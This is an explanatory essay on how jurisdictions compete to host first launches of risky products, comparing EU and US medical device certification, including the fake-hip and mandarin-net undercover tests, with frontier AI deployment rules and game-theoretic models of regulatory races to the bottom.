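# Competition between jurisdictions for first deployment: medical devices, frontier AI and safety standards

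## How devices and AI models reach their first market

In competition for first deployment, jurisdictions vie to be the place where a new and possibly dangerous product first reaches users. A government may gain from an early launch because its patients or firms get the product sooner and investment may follow. The developer can start where the rules are least strict. From the 1990s to the 2010s, Europe drew early launches of high-risk medical devices, some of which seriously harmed patients. Similar competition could now arise over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, whose developers face different rules from the European Union, California and the US federal government.

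A *first launch*, or first deployment, is the first time a product becomes available to users outside its developer, in any jurisdiction. *Regulatory arbitrage* means choosing a place, a certifier or a legal category because its rules are easier to satisfy. In a *race to the bottom*, governments loosen their rules in turn for fear of losing business to each other. Firms can engage in arbitrage even when no government changes its rules, so evidence of arbitrage alone does not show that a race is happening.

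### Two routes for a high-risk device

Europe and the United States both classify medical devices by the harm they could do. The EU has four classes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) lists sticking plasters under class I, dental filling material under class IIa, X-ray machines under class IIb, and heart valves, hip replacements and breast implants under class III. The United States has three classes, and the two systems differed most over the highest-risk devices.

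A group of laws from the 1990s, the *Directives*, governed medical devices in Europe until May 2021, when the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (the *MDR*) replaced them. Under the Directives, *notified bodies* rather than government authorities approved devices before sale. A notified body is an organisation, often private and paid by the manufacturer, that an EU member state designates to certify products. The Commission counted around 80 in 2012. A national *designating authority* appoints and supervises them.

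The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993) set out the main steps. A manufacturer could apply to any notified body designated for the task. For a class III device, the manufacturer could have the body either examine the design and audit the firm's whole quality system, or examine a specimen of the device, in which case the firm had to add a separate check on production. A favourable decision lasted up to five years, after which the firm could apply to extend it. Once the manufacturer had applied the *CE marking*, no member state in the EU single market could obstruct the device's sale. A government that judged a marked device dangerous could still withdraw it from its own market, but only as an interim measure, and it had to give the Commission its reasons.

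*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) reviewed the research on both systems and described the European standard of proof as limited, requiring that a device work as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

In the United States, a single federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews devices itself. Its *premarket approval* track is meant for Class III devices, which sustain life, prevent serious impairment of health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes this as the agency's most stringent device application. The manufacturer submits laboratory studies and clinical investigations, and may not sell the device until the FDA finds valid scientific evidence that it is safe and effective.

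Effectiveness is a higher bar than performance, because a stent can perform as intended by holding an artery open without improving the patient's health. The American evidence often fell short of that ideal. Kramer and colleagues, citing work by Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, report that only 27% of the 123 studies behind 78 heart and vascular devices that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2007 assigned patients at random. About 88% of the main endpoints were stand-ins for the outcomes patients care about, such as survival.

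The less demanding American route is *510(k) clearance*. The manufacturer must compare its device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale for the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the change raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old. The FDA said in January 2009 that it usually decided within 90 days and did not inspect the factory first. Since the predicate could itself have been cleared through 510(k), a series of devices could reach the market through comparison alone.

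Some high-risk devices took this lighter track. The FDA had never set a date from which certain types on sale before 1976 would need premarket approval, so newer versions could still use 510(k). From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k) and approved roughly 170 original applications for premarket approval, according to US Government Accountability Office figures that Kramer and colleagues reproduce. Only about 1% of newly marketed devices went through full premarket approval, and the familiar contrast between a strict America and a permissive Europe holds best for those devices.

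An implantable defibrillator whose lead runs under the skin instead of through a vein went through both the European and US systems. According to Kramer, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices*, it went on sale in Europe in 2009 after a study of 55 patients, and the public could not find out which notified body had certified it or on what data. As a condition of approval, the FDA required a follow-up study of 1,600 patients as part of *post-market surveillance*, the collection and analysis of evidence about a product after its launch. Under the EU Directives, neither notified bodies nor national authorities had the power to require such a study.

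### How a frontier AI model reaches users

A *frontier AI model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It reaches people in stages, and a developer can stop at any stage or skip one.

AI developers first use a model inside their own company, before or without releasing it publicly, which is called *internal deployment*. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that a company may let an internal model run code on its servers or start training other models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public did, and cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best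 public ones.

In a limited release, a company gives selected outsiders access to a model. Anthropic released its Mythos model this way in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Unlike internal deployment, a limited release counts as a first launch because the users are outside the company.

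Most people use AI models through remote access. The model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send it requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. The developer can monitor use, change the model quickly or cut off a customer. It can also withhold a model or feature from users in some countries while offering it in others (*geographic withholding*).

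The developer can instead publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Anyone in any country with suitable hardware can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

In December 2026, no statute in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom required a regulator or certifier to approve a frontier model before any of these stages. The legal checks that existed were mostly duties to assess and disclose, and they applied mainly to release.

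In the EU the trigger is "placing on the market", a phrase used in both the device Directives and the AI Act of 2024. Kwon and Casper explain that the Act and its Code of Practice call for a detailed Model Report at that point if the model poses systemic risk. The provider writes the report, and CSIS notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluation. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, is similar. According to the law firm Freshfields, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. These duties apply to both remote access and downloadable weights. They should also cover a limited release to paying customers, but may not cover one meant purely for testing.

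The two jurisdictions differ on internal deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Kwon and Casper add that these developers must send the state regular confidential summaries, but that the law leaves key terms undefined and provides no independent verification.

It is unclear whether the EU Act covers internal deployment, and Pistillo argues both sides. A recital treats a model as "placed on the market" once its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies do roughly this when they give a model tools and permissions for in-house work, and Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for coverage. But the same recital excludes models used solely for research before their release, as well as purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others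 and do not affect people's rights. The Act's coverage also depends on geography, so a company that used a model only in California, and shared none of its output with staff in Europe, would seem to fall outside it.

US federal law required no check at any stage, although the government had gained access to leading models before release under what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that three bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, and that one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would require testing before internal deployment as well. None had become law. Britain had no frontier AI statute either. Its AI Security Institute tests models, but companies can decline, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a LessWrong forum post.

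### Three contests

"Competition between regulators" can refer to three separate contests, with different rivals and different prizes.

Certifiers compete for clients. A notified body earns fees from the manufacturers it judges, and under the Directives those manufacturers could switch to another. They could therefore look for the certifier most likely to approve their product, a practice called *certifier shopping*, which exposed faults in the notified-body system that later scandals made public. Two certifiers in the same city can compete this way without any rivalry between governments. The United States had a small version, since the FDA let makers of certain devices send their 510(k) submissions to recognised private reviewers. For frontier AI this competition had barely begun in December 2026, because no statute in force required a developer to hire a certifier. An Illinois law, signed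 by the governor on 6 July 2026, will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first such requirement in any US state. The White House has set an earlier deadline, 31 December 2026, for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

States inside one market compete for business. An EU country that supervises its notified bodies lightly may attract certification work and fees, while every country in the single market shares the risk from the devices. In 2012 the European Commission complained of "significant differences" in how member states appointed and monitored notified bodies. Deliberate leniency could explain these differences, but a lack of staff or expertise at some authorities could explain them equally well. The Commission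 proposed *joint assessments*, in which a team from several member states and the Commission inspects a notified body.

An American state with permissive AI rules cannot exempt developers from California's, whereas a medical device certificate from one EU country bound all the others. A developer that wants Californian users therefore gains little by launching from a state with lighter rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

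Large markets compete for first launches. The FDA gave no weight to a CE marking, and European regulators gave none to FDA approval, so a company that wanted both markets had to satisfy both systems and could choose only the order. *Reliance*, in which one regulator uses another's approval or inspection in place of its own, would reduce that separation. European officials openly valued speed, and the European Commission wanted its revised framework to give innovative devices "rapid and cost-efficient market access" while also strengthening patient safety.

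Companies often introduced medical devices in Europe before the United States. Kramer and colleagues cite a study by Gollaher and Goodall of 46 devices that needed premarket approval, which reached the European market about three years earlier on average. For devices on the 510(k) track, the gap was about four months and had shrunk to 18 days by 2010. The study drew its sample from 12 companies, was not peer-reviewed, and used methods that could favour the industry's view. A separate analysis by Ralph Jugo, a consultant to device firms, found a similar lag of 3.5 years across 23 devices, though he had to estimate some of the European dates. The evidence that Europe came first is believable for the riskiest devices and weak for the rest. Neither this pattern nor manufacturers' choice of lenient certifiers can show that Europe set its rules in order to beat the United States.

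Launch order is harder to interpret for AI models. A developer can open an API in a hundred countries at once, so any preference among jurisdictions is more likely to show in which countries it excludes or serves later.

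## When competition for launches lowers a safety standard

Suppose two countries each require a safety test before a product's first launch, and a developer will launch in one of them. Each government can keep the test or drop it. Hosting the launch is worth *G* to a country. An untested launch adds harm *H* worldwide, and each of the two countries bears a share *a* of it. If both governments make the same choice, each country has a one-half chance of hosting the launch. If only one drops the test, the launch goes there.

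*H* is the harm the test would have prevented minus what users gain from having the product sooner. The problem arises only for tests worth keeping. If a test delays good products and catches nothing, *H* is zero or negative and dropping the test is an improvement.

Let *G* be 24 and *H* be 100. One country's payoffs are then as follows.

| Share of harm each country bears | Both keep the test | It drops the test alone | It keeps the test alone | Both drop the test |
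|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 14 | −10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 4 | −20 | −8 |

When each country bears a tenth of the harm, a government whose neighbour keeps the test gets 14 by dropping its own (24 minus 10) and 12 by keeping it. If the neighbour drops the test, the government gets 2 by dropping its own and −10 by keeping it. Each government does better by dropping the test whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 2 each, when they could have had 12 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The pair gains nothing by dropping the test, because the launch would have gone to one of them anyway, and 80 of the 100 units of harm fall on countries that had no say.

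When each government bears a fifth, dropping the test alone yields only 4, so neither wants to go first. But if its neighbour has already dropped the test, a government gets −20 by keeping it and −8 by dropping it too. The outcome is therefore stable if both governments keep the test or if both drop it.

A government always gains by dropping the test if its share of the harm is below the point where *aH* = *G*/2, which is 12% in this example. If its share is larger, it should keep the test when it thinks the chance that its neighbour will also keep it is above *G*/(2*aH*). That threshold is 60% when each country bears a fifth of the harm, and 24% when each bears half. Small countries have the most reason to drop the test, because they have few of the world's users and so bear little of the harm.

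The two cases call for different remedies. At a share of one tenth, a mutual promise needs enforcement, because each side gains 2 by breaking it. A penalty slightly above 2 would make the promise worth keeping as long as the other side kept it too, but only a penalty above 12 would make a government keep its test after its neighbour had dropped theirs. Retaliation can also deter defection, without an outside authority. If each government would respond to a dropped test by permanently dropping its own, a government that defects gains 2 on this launch but loses 10 on every later one. That is enough to deter a government that gives the next launch at least a sixth of the weight of this one.

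At a share of one fifth, each government wants to keep the test if it believes the other will, so they need only assurance of that. Published test results, advance notice of rule changes or mutual inspections could help provide it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern among firms. In their model, two AI developers choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and they share a risk of disaster once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At moderate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only mutual restraint is.

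That last result does not carry over to the two-country model, because a government that keeps its test cannot stop an untested launch in the other country, however large *H* is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can lower the shared risk by pausing, at least until its rival catches up. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A government that quietly waived a test would similarly gain a lead before the other government responded.

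### When the host bears the harm

Whether competition lowers a standard depends on both where the harm falls and how large it is. *Noncooperative Equilibria in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations are Endogenous* (1995) models two regions and a firm whose factories pollute only the region they stand in. If the pollution is tolerable, the regions usually undercut each other's standards to attract a factory. If it is bad enough, each wants the factory in the other region, and they are likely to raise their standards until the firm closes.

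The same change to the launch model gives a similar result. Suppose all the extra harm falls on the host. If that harm is below 12, both governments drop the test. Between 12 and 24, they may both keep it or both drop it. Above 24, an untested launch is a net loss to its host, so each government keeps the test whatever the other does. A heart valve is close to the case where the host bears all the harm, because any harm falls on the patients who receive it, and the early patients live where it launches first. An AI model with downloadable weights is close to the opposite case, since people anywhere can misuse it or suffer from its misuse.

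### Rewards for the stricter country

A large market can make a safety test a condition of sale. A country that drops the same test then has less to offer companies, because they must still pass it to sell in the large market. The same applies to an American state with lighter AI rules than California's. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the EU exports its standards this way, without treaties or the cooperation of other governments.

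The Brussels effect depends on demanding conditions, which Crum (2025) reviews in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. The market must be large, and its regulator must be capable and inclined to set high standards. Companies must be unable to take their business elsewhere and must find it costly to make a separate version for the strict market. The EU's data protection law met these conditions well enough that Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide.

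A condition of sale controls what people in the strict market can buy, but a developer can still sell the product elsewhere first. Suppose a test takes two years, the strict market is worth 40 to the developer, and two years of early sales elsewhere are worth 8. The developer can earn the 8 by selling the product untested, then finish the test and earn the 40. Makers of high-risk devices did something close to this in Europe, so any benefit Europeans got from American testing came late. The Brussels effect protects the first users only if the developer cannot profitably separate the two markets, or if the strict market refuses products that have already launched untested elsewhere.

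Crum doubts that the EU's AI Act will set a world standard. The risks of AI are uncertain, unlike the familiar harms that data protection law dealt with, and the AI market may not concentrate around a few giants as the internet platform market did. The Act is mostly procedural and leaves much undecided. Crum expects regulators to watch each other and copy selectively.

Buyers can also reward strictness. In the case where each country bears a tenth of the harm, buyers' distrust of untested products might lower the value of hosting an untested launch from 24 to 20. A government that dropped the test alone would then get 10, less than the 12 from keeping it. The same is true for any value below 22, so a discount of just over 8% is enough to turn a problem of enforcement into one of assurance, in which each government does better to keep the test if it expects the other to keep it. The bad outcome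 is still possible, because a government whose neighbour has dropped the test does better to drop it too.

Buyers must be able to tell good regulators from bad ones, however. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) simulate populations of users, AI developers and regulators, who copy their most successful peers. Enforcement costs a regulator money, and the regulator earns funding whenever users adopt the product. If users cannot see which regulators enforce the rules, a regulator always does better by skimping on enforcement, and harsher punishment of unsafe developers does not help. Enforcement can pay for itself if users trust only regulators with a good record and enforcement is not too expensive.

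The model leaves out competition between countries and harm to people who never use the product, both of which matter here. A hospital may refuse an untested implant to protect its patients, but customers have much less reason to refuse an AI model that criminals could use against strangers.

A reputation for strictness might even attract developers, if approval by a respected regulator helps them raise money or sell abroad. Suppose some launches go to the country that kept its test when the rules differ. If each country again bears a tenth of the harm, a government gains by dropping its test alone only if at least about 86% of launches go to the country with the weaker rule. Below about 65%, a government does better to keep its test whatever its neighbour does. A race to the bottom therefore happens only if developers respond strongly to leniency.

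*The Race to the Middle*, a *Notre Dame Law Review* article about American states, argues that states are pulled towards mainstream regulation by companies' demand for familiar rules, the benefits of rules that work together across state lines, and the wish to avoid federal intervention.

### Governments and companies moving in turn

In the two-country model, each government makes one choice and the developer makes almost none. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a longer game in which companies respond to rules and governments respond in turn.

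The local game takes the rest of the world as given. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rules by moving an activity to a country with easier ones while still hoping to serve customers in the original country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and offered the resulting service to Europeans. In a different case, a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe. The US Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which required American companies to produce such data wherever they kept it. The local game can end with no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market.

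Internationally, governments also compete with each other, and companies can influence the rules by sharing the profits of evasion with a country that regulates them leniently. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which long presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base within the EU. As technology companies brought jobs and exports, Ireland had more reason to please them, while other EU countries bore part of the harm. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched Ireland's incentives.

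Such an offer can undo the protection that comes from a government bearing more of the harm. When a government bore one fifth of the harm, being the only one to drop the test was worth 4 to it, and keeping the test was worth 12. A developer could make undercutting worthwhile again by offering jobs or investment worth more than 8 if the government dropped the test.

Global competition over regulation has four possible outcomes: separate national regimes that tolerate some evasion, negotiated harmonisation, one jurisdiction's rules spreading through the Brussels effect, and fragmentation into incompatible regimes. The outcome depends on how far governments' preferences differ and how much companies lose by making separate products. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because governments consider AI leadership too important to accept foreign rules.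 They also warn that companies may play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom. In a shorter account, they interpret the US turn towards lighter regulation in 2025 as a signal meant to attract AI investment.

The framework clearly shows which moves are open to each side, but it assigns no numerical payoffs, so it cannot show how large a prize or how small a share of the harm would lead a government to loosen its rules. The prize in the framework is leadership in AI, which a country could pursue without hosting any first launches. Lancieri and colleagues also consider evasion relatively rare, partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws.

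### Why developers release early

Developers have their own reasons to hurry, even under a single government. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites 2016 work by Armstrong and colleagues that extended the idea to AI and showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this to the release date. Two firms each develop a model whose quality rises with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Harm to society falls as quality rises. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

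*e*^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × *s*

where the first term discounts later income at rate *r*, *v* is what a model of quality *q* is worth to consumers, and *s* is the firm's market share. The first to release gets a share α, which is more than half, and the second gets the rest.

Both firms would like to wait, but each fears that the other will go first. They therefore release as soon as leading is as profitable as letting the rival lead and following at the best later date. In Qi's worked example, where the first firm takes 70% of the market and the discount rate is 10% per unit of time, both firms release at time 0.38, when quality is about 32% of its maximum. A firm with no rival would wait until 2.40. The best date for society is 2.64, when quality is about 93%. Adding a third firm makes the problem worse by bringing release forward to about 0.17.

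In this model, a minimum quality standard solves the problem because neither firm can release before reaching the right level. A tax equal to the harm raises quality at release only to 0.78, because the firm that releases first still wins the larger share.

Qi claims that mandatory delays lead firms to release less developed models. Suppose a firm must declare its model finished and then wait for a fixed period while reviewers examine it, with no changes allowed. Firms would then race to declare. Qi concludes that they would declare earlier by the full length of the delay and launch on the same date as before. In the worked example, a delay of 0.19 would cut quality at release from 32% to about 17%.

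The payoffs in the paper do not support this conclusion. A delay that applies to both firms postpones the leader's and the follower's income equally, so it cancels out of the comparison between them. The firms should still declare at 0.38 and then launch 0.19 later, with a model of the same quality as before.

The delay would backfire only if something tied firms to the original launch date. A competitor in a country without a waiting period might do that, because a firm subject to the delay would have to freeze its model sooner to launch at the same time. Qi does not model this case, the most important one when jurisdictions compete, but notes that a standard binding only in the EU leaves firms free to release earlier elsewhere. Qi also finds that a delay raises quality if developers can keep improving the model while they wait, and accepts that a review that screened out bad models could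 do more good than harm.

The larger weakness is the assumption that a better model is a safer one. This is reasonable for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes as its developers refine it, but much less so for a model that can find software vulnerabilities, because further development may make it more dangerous.

### Races to the bottom in other fields

Research on other kinds of regulation gives reason to doubt that such races are common. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed the literature on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance. A race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. The survey found that both conditions held only in rare circumstances. More often, politics within each jurisdiction produced lasting differences in rules.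 Where rules did converge, it was usually through deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

These findings apply only partly to first launches, because a company can change the order in which it enters markets far more easily than it can move a factory or a bank. The first condition may therefore be easier to meet for devices and AI models than in the fields that Carruthers and Lamoreaux surveyed, but meeting it does not satisfy the second.

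## How manufacturers could choose a lenient certifier in Europe

A company that wanted to sell a new metal hip implant, a class III device, in Europe in 2011 needed a certificate from a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2012), 24 European countries, Turkey and Australia had designated 78 notified bodies by August 2011. The company could choose among those able to assess high-risk implants.

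### From quotation to sale

The company first compared certifiers' offers. Certifiers quoted between €2,750 and €50,000 for a certificate, plus charges for annual checks, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a press release from the BMJ, a British medical journal. They also competed on speed and on the success rates they promised. Manufacturers paid the certifiers, so a certifier known for refusing devices risked losing income.

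A company could not lawfully apply to several bodies at once (Mesh Medical Device News Desk), but it could try one after another. Andrew Miller, the MP who presented a parliamentary committee's report on implants to the House of Commons, objected that earlier refusals counted as commercially confidential (Parallel Parliament, 2013). A hospital could see that an implant had a certificate but could not find out that another body had refused it.

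The company then sent its chosen certifier a technical file, which described the device's design and intended use and included a clinical evaluation. The Directives required this evaluation to rest on clinical data "as a general rule" (quoted in Kyhlstedt, *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, 2022). The data could come from a study of the implant itself or from studies of a similar device. *Europeans are left to their own devices* (Cohen and Billingsley, BMJ, 2011) explained that a study of the implant did not have to assign patients at random or measure effectiveness. A company that claimed its device resembled an existing one needed only a comparative review of the literature. *Medical Implants* (2012), a submission to the same parliamentary committee by the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ, complained that the Directives left clinical evidence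 to the notified body's discretion.

Miller thought the similarity argument was reasonable in most cases but risky for implants, because a small change in design or material can alter how a device behaves in the body. As with American 510(k) clearance, a series of small changes could also produce a device very different from the one surgeons first tested. Miller accepted that studying every device clinically would be impractical, since Europe had hundreds of thousands of them.

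The certifier's staff assessed the device's technical file and audited the factory. National regulators audited the certifiers, but usually dealt with an individual device only if something went wrong after launch.

If the certifier was satisfied, it issued a certificate, and the company could apply the CE marking and sell the hip in 32 countries: the then 27 EU members, four associated states and Turkey. Several other countries accepted the marking as evidence for their own approvals. The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* cites an estimate by the broadcaster ABC that about 90% of the high-risk devices approved in Australia had been assessed in the EU.

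The reasons for approving a device stayed secret. Cohen and Billingsley asked 192 manufacturers for the clinical data behind their devices and were refused. Notified bodies would not explain why they had approved devices that were later recalled, saying that the manufacturer was their client. Even the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), did not know exactly which class III devices notified bodies had cleared for use in Britain. In the United States, the FDA published its scientific reasons for allowing each class III device on the market.

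### Why the weakest certifier mattered most

Every certificate had the same legal force, so a patient in Sweden was only as well protected as the least demanding certifier in the system required. Even if 77 of the 78 bodies had raised their standards, a manufacturer could still have sold its product everywhere by finding the one that had not.

Repeated applications could have produced a similar result even if no certifier was deliberately lenient. Suppose each certifier had a 5% chance of mistakenly passing a particular dangerous implant, independently of the others. A manufacturer prepared to apply to up to ten certifiers would have about a 40% chance of approval. At the highest price quoted above, ten applications would cost €500,000. In practice, certifiers would make some of the same mistakes, so the chance of approval would be lower, and each refusal would delay the manufacturer.

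A weak designating authority had a wider effect, because it decided which certifiers could operate and for which devices. The European Commission called the Directives' minimum requirements for notified bodies "very vague". National authorities had written a handbook on designating certifiers, but following it was voluntary, and nothing ensured that they all supervised by the same criteria. Cohen and Billingsley quote an MHRA meeting record that mentions notified bodies with only two or three staff.

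The country that supervised a lenient certifier usually bore little of the harm, because most of the patients lived elsewhere in the EU. Slovakia, for example, had about 1% of the EU's population. But the country also gained little, since certification fees were small relative to a national economy. The certifier, which kept the fee while patients suffered the injuries, had a much stronger incentive to be lenient.

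This reasoning shows how low a standard a determined manufacturer could meet and still get a device certified. The average device may have met a higher standard, since a company worried about lawsuits or its reputation might prefer a strict certifier.

### The fake hip

In October 2012 the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, published the results of an undercover test of the system. Their reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company that made a large-diameter metal-on-metal hip, the Changi TMH (Total Metal Hip). They had modelled this fictitious device on an implant withdrawn worldwide in 2010. The device's file openly stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, so a competent reviewer could have identified the problem by reading it.

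The BMJ's editor reported in *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012) that the journal's ethics committee had approved the plan for the investigation, and argued that the journalists could not have got the information any other way.

The reporters asked 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotations. According to the European Public Health Alliance's article *New scandal over Medical Devices* (2012), four raised concerns about the implant and three were happy to approve it straight away. Only a few would have insisted on a clinical study, and many could not specify what form it should take. For some, a literature review on a similar hip implant would have been enough.

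An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, said that ITC was on the side of manufacturers and their products, "not on the side of patients". ITC later replied that it had acted in full accordance with the law. Newcastle University's summary of the newspaper's story, *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, reports that ITC also varied its fee according to whether the application passed. Such a fee gives a certifier a direct financial reason not to refuse an application.

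ITC had a partner in South Korea. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul where four men from "ITC in Asia" gave what amounted to a sales pitch. They said they had more than 1,000 clients, offered a "competitive" fee, and did "all the results" for Asian companies that applied to the Czech body. The BMJ found three legally separate companies there under one umbrella organisation. One carried out notified-body work across Asia, and the other two advised manufacturers on how to gain approval. European law banned certifiers from giving such advice directly, because they would then be judging their own work.

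In Slovakia, a notified body called EVPU said it was prepared to "cross the line" and advise the company while assessing its submission. EVPU also explained how easily the company could set up a British representative so that the Chinese-made hip would legally count as British, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. An executive at the Budapest office of SGS, a large international certifier, suggested a similar arrangement through a Hungarian company. EVPU declined to comment. SGS said that the conversation was a proper discussion of own-brand labelling and that its technical review would have found the hip's problems and denied it a CE marking.

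Two certifiers in Turkey offered to relax their requirements to speed up approval. An employee of a Turkish certifier called certification a "money making business" in which certifiers dropped their standards to attract more work. A Hungarian certifier told the reporters that its clients rarely failed, "if ever".

The fake hip in the investigation did not receive a European certificate, though some accounts imply that Europe approved it. The reporters submitted and paid for a full application in Slovakia. The certifier accepted the design and confirmed that it would approve the device once it had received manufacturing documents and visited the factory. Newcastle University's summary also mentions a provisional approval in the Czech Republic.

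The remaining conditions would probably have exposed the hoax, since there was no factory to visit. They would have done much less to stop a real company from selling the same hip. A factory visit checks that a company can make its product as described, but the Changi's flaw was in its design, which the certifier had already accepted.

### Did the reporters pick the worst certifiers?

The reporters did not choose the 14 bodies at random. EPHA reports only one selection rule, that the bodies could certify high-risk devices, so the reporters may have favoured places with a reputation for leniency. Ten of the 14 raised no concerns, but this result cannot show how a typical European certifier would have behaved. Miller's committee heard no evidence against the six British bodies.

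This objection matters much less if the investigation is treated as a test of certifier shopping, because a manufacturer with a weak product would also seek out the bodies with the most lenient reputation. Even if every certifier that the reporters did not visit would have rejected the hip, three willing bodies were more than enough to get it onto the European market. Four others did raise concerns, which shows that the response to the same device could depend on the certifier.

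The reliance on first meetings is a more serious weakness, because staff trying to win a client may promise more than the assessors would later deliver. SGS made essentially this defence. The Slovak application is the best evidence against it, because the certifier had been paid, had the file, and still accepted the design.

### The fruit net

Jet Schouten, a Dutch journalist then working for the consumer programme *Radar*, ran a similar test with a different kind of implant. Around 2012, Schouten received a letter from a woman in severe pain after surgeons had implanted a transvaginal mesh, a plastic net used to support organs that have slipped out of place, often after childbirth. Schouten found women around the world with the same story, but the Dutch government said it had received no complaints. According to *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed five years after*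 (Molina Acosta, 2023), an interview with Schouten, the team then cut up the net from a bag of mandarins, photographed it, and presented it as a new mesh while filming with a hidden camera.

Schouten, working with an Oxford academic, gave an Austrian notified body a fake literature review and falsely claimed that the net was equivalent to meshes already on sale. In 2015 the body saw "no problem" with approving the product, according to The Medical Republic. This test also ended without a certificate. SNITEM, the French device industry's association, counted the story of the mandarin net among the "énormités" (outrageous claims) it wanted to correct, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Polémique sur les DM le SNITEM répond*.

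Schouten's test led to the Implant Files, the investigation into the device industry that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2018 with reporters in 36 countries. The test is often described as part of that investigation, but it came earlier.

The hip file accurately described a dangerous product, so the certifiers who welcomed it had either missed the warning or ignored it. The mesh file contained false claims, which a reviewer could have discovered only by checking the cited studies or examining the material. Any regulator that relies on manufacturers' documents, including the FDA, can be deceived this way. The similarity route made the deception much easier, though, because Schouten did not have to invent a clinical trial of the net itself. The mesh test is weaker evidence about the whole market than the hip investigation because it shows how only one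 certifier reacted.

### What officials knew, and how the industry replied

The Commission had published similar conclusions in September 2012, a month before the fake-hip story. National authorities and manufacturers had reported uneven supervision and differences in how thoroughly notified bodies assessed devices. The differences were particularly large in how the bodies reviewed clinical evaluations and used existing powers, such as unannounced factory inspections. The notified bodies themselves acknowledged the differences. A 2005 EU report, quoted by Cohen and Billingsley, had already noted the lack of clear rules for judging whether clinical data were sufficient.

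The Commission described a case in which manufacturers of a new type of catheter complained that a notified body had assessed a competitor's version badly. After a long investigation, the responsible country withdrew the body's designation for that type of device because the body could not show that it had the necessary expertise. Supervision eventually worked in this case, but only after rival companies complained. They had a commercial reason to do so and enough technical knowledge to recognise a poor assessment, while patients and doctors rarely had either.

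Standards could also differ within one country. A reader who responded to the BMJ's article *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* said that three German certifiers with TÜV in their names were separate competitors with quite different policies on clinical data. This is only one person's comment, but it fits the wider pattern. The stricter rules of the MDR have not entirely removed the problem. Four years after they took effect, the BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents European medical societies, still found no guarantee of predictable results when different notified bodies reviewed devices of the same type.

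The Commission studied the scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone and still did not consider the system "fundamentally unsound". The scandal is poor evidence that manufacturers shopped for lenient certifiers, because the implant maker had departed from the design its certifier approved.

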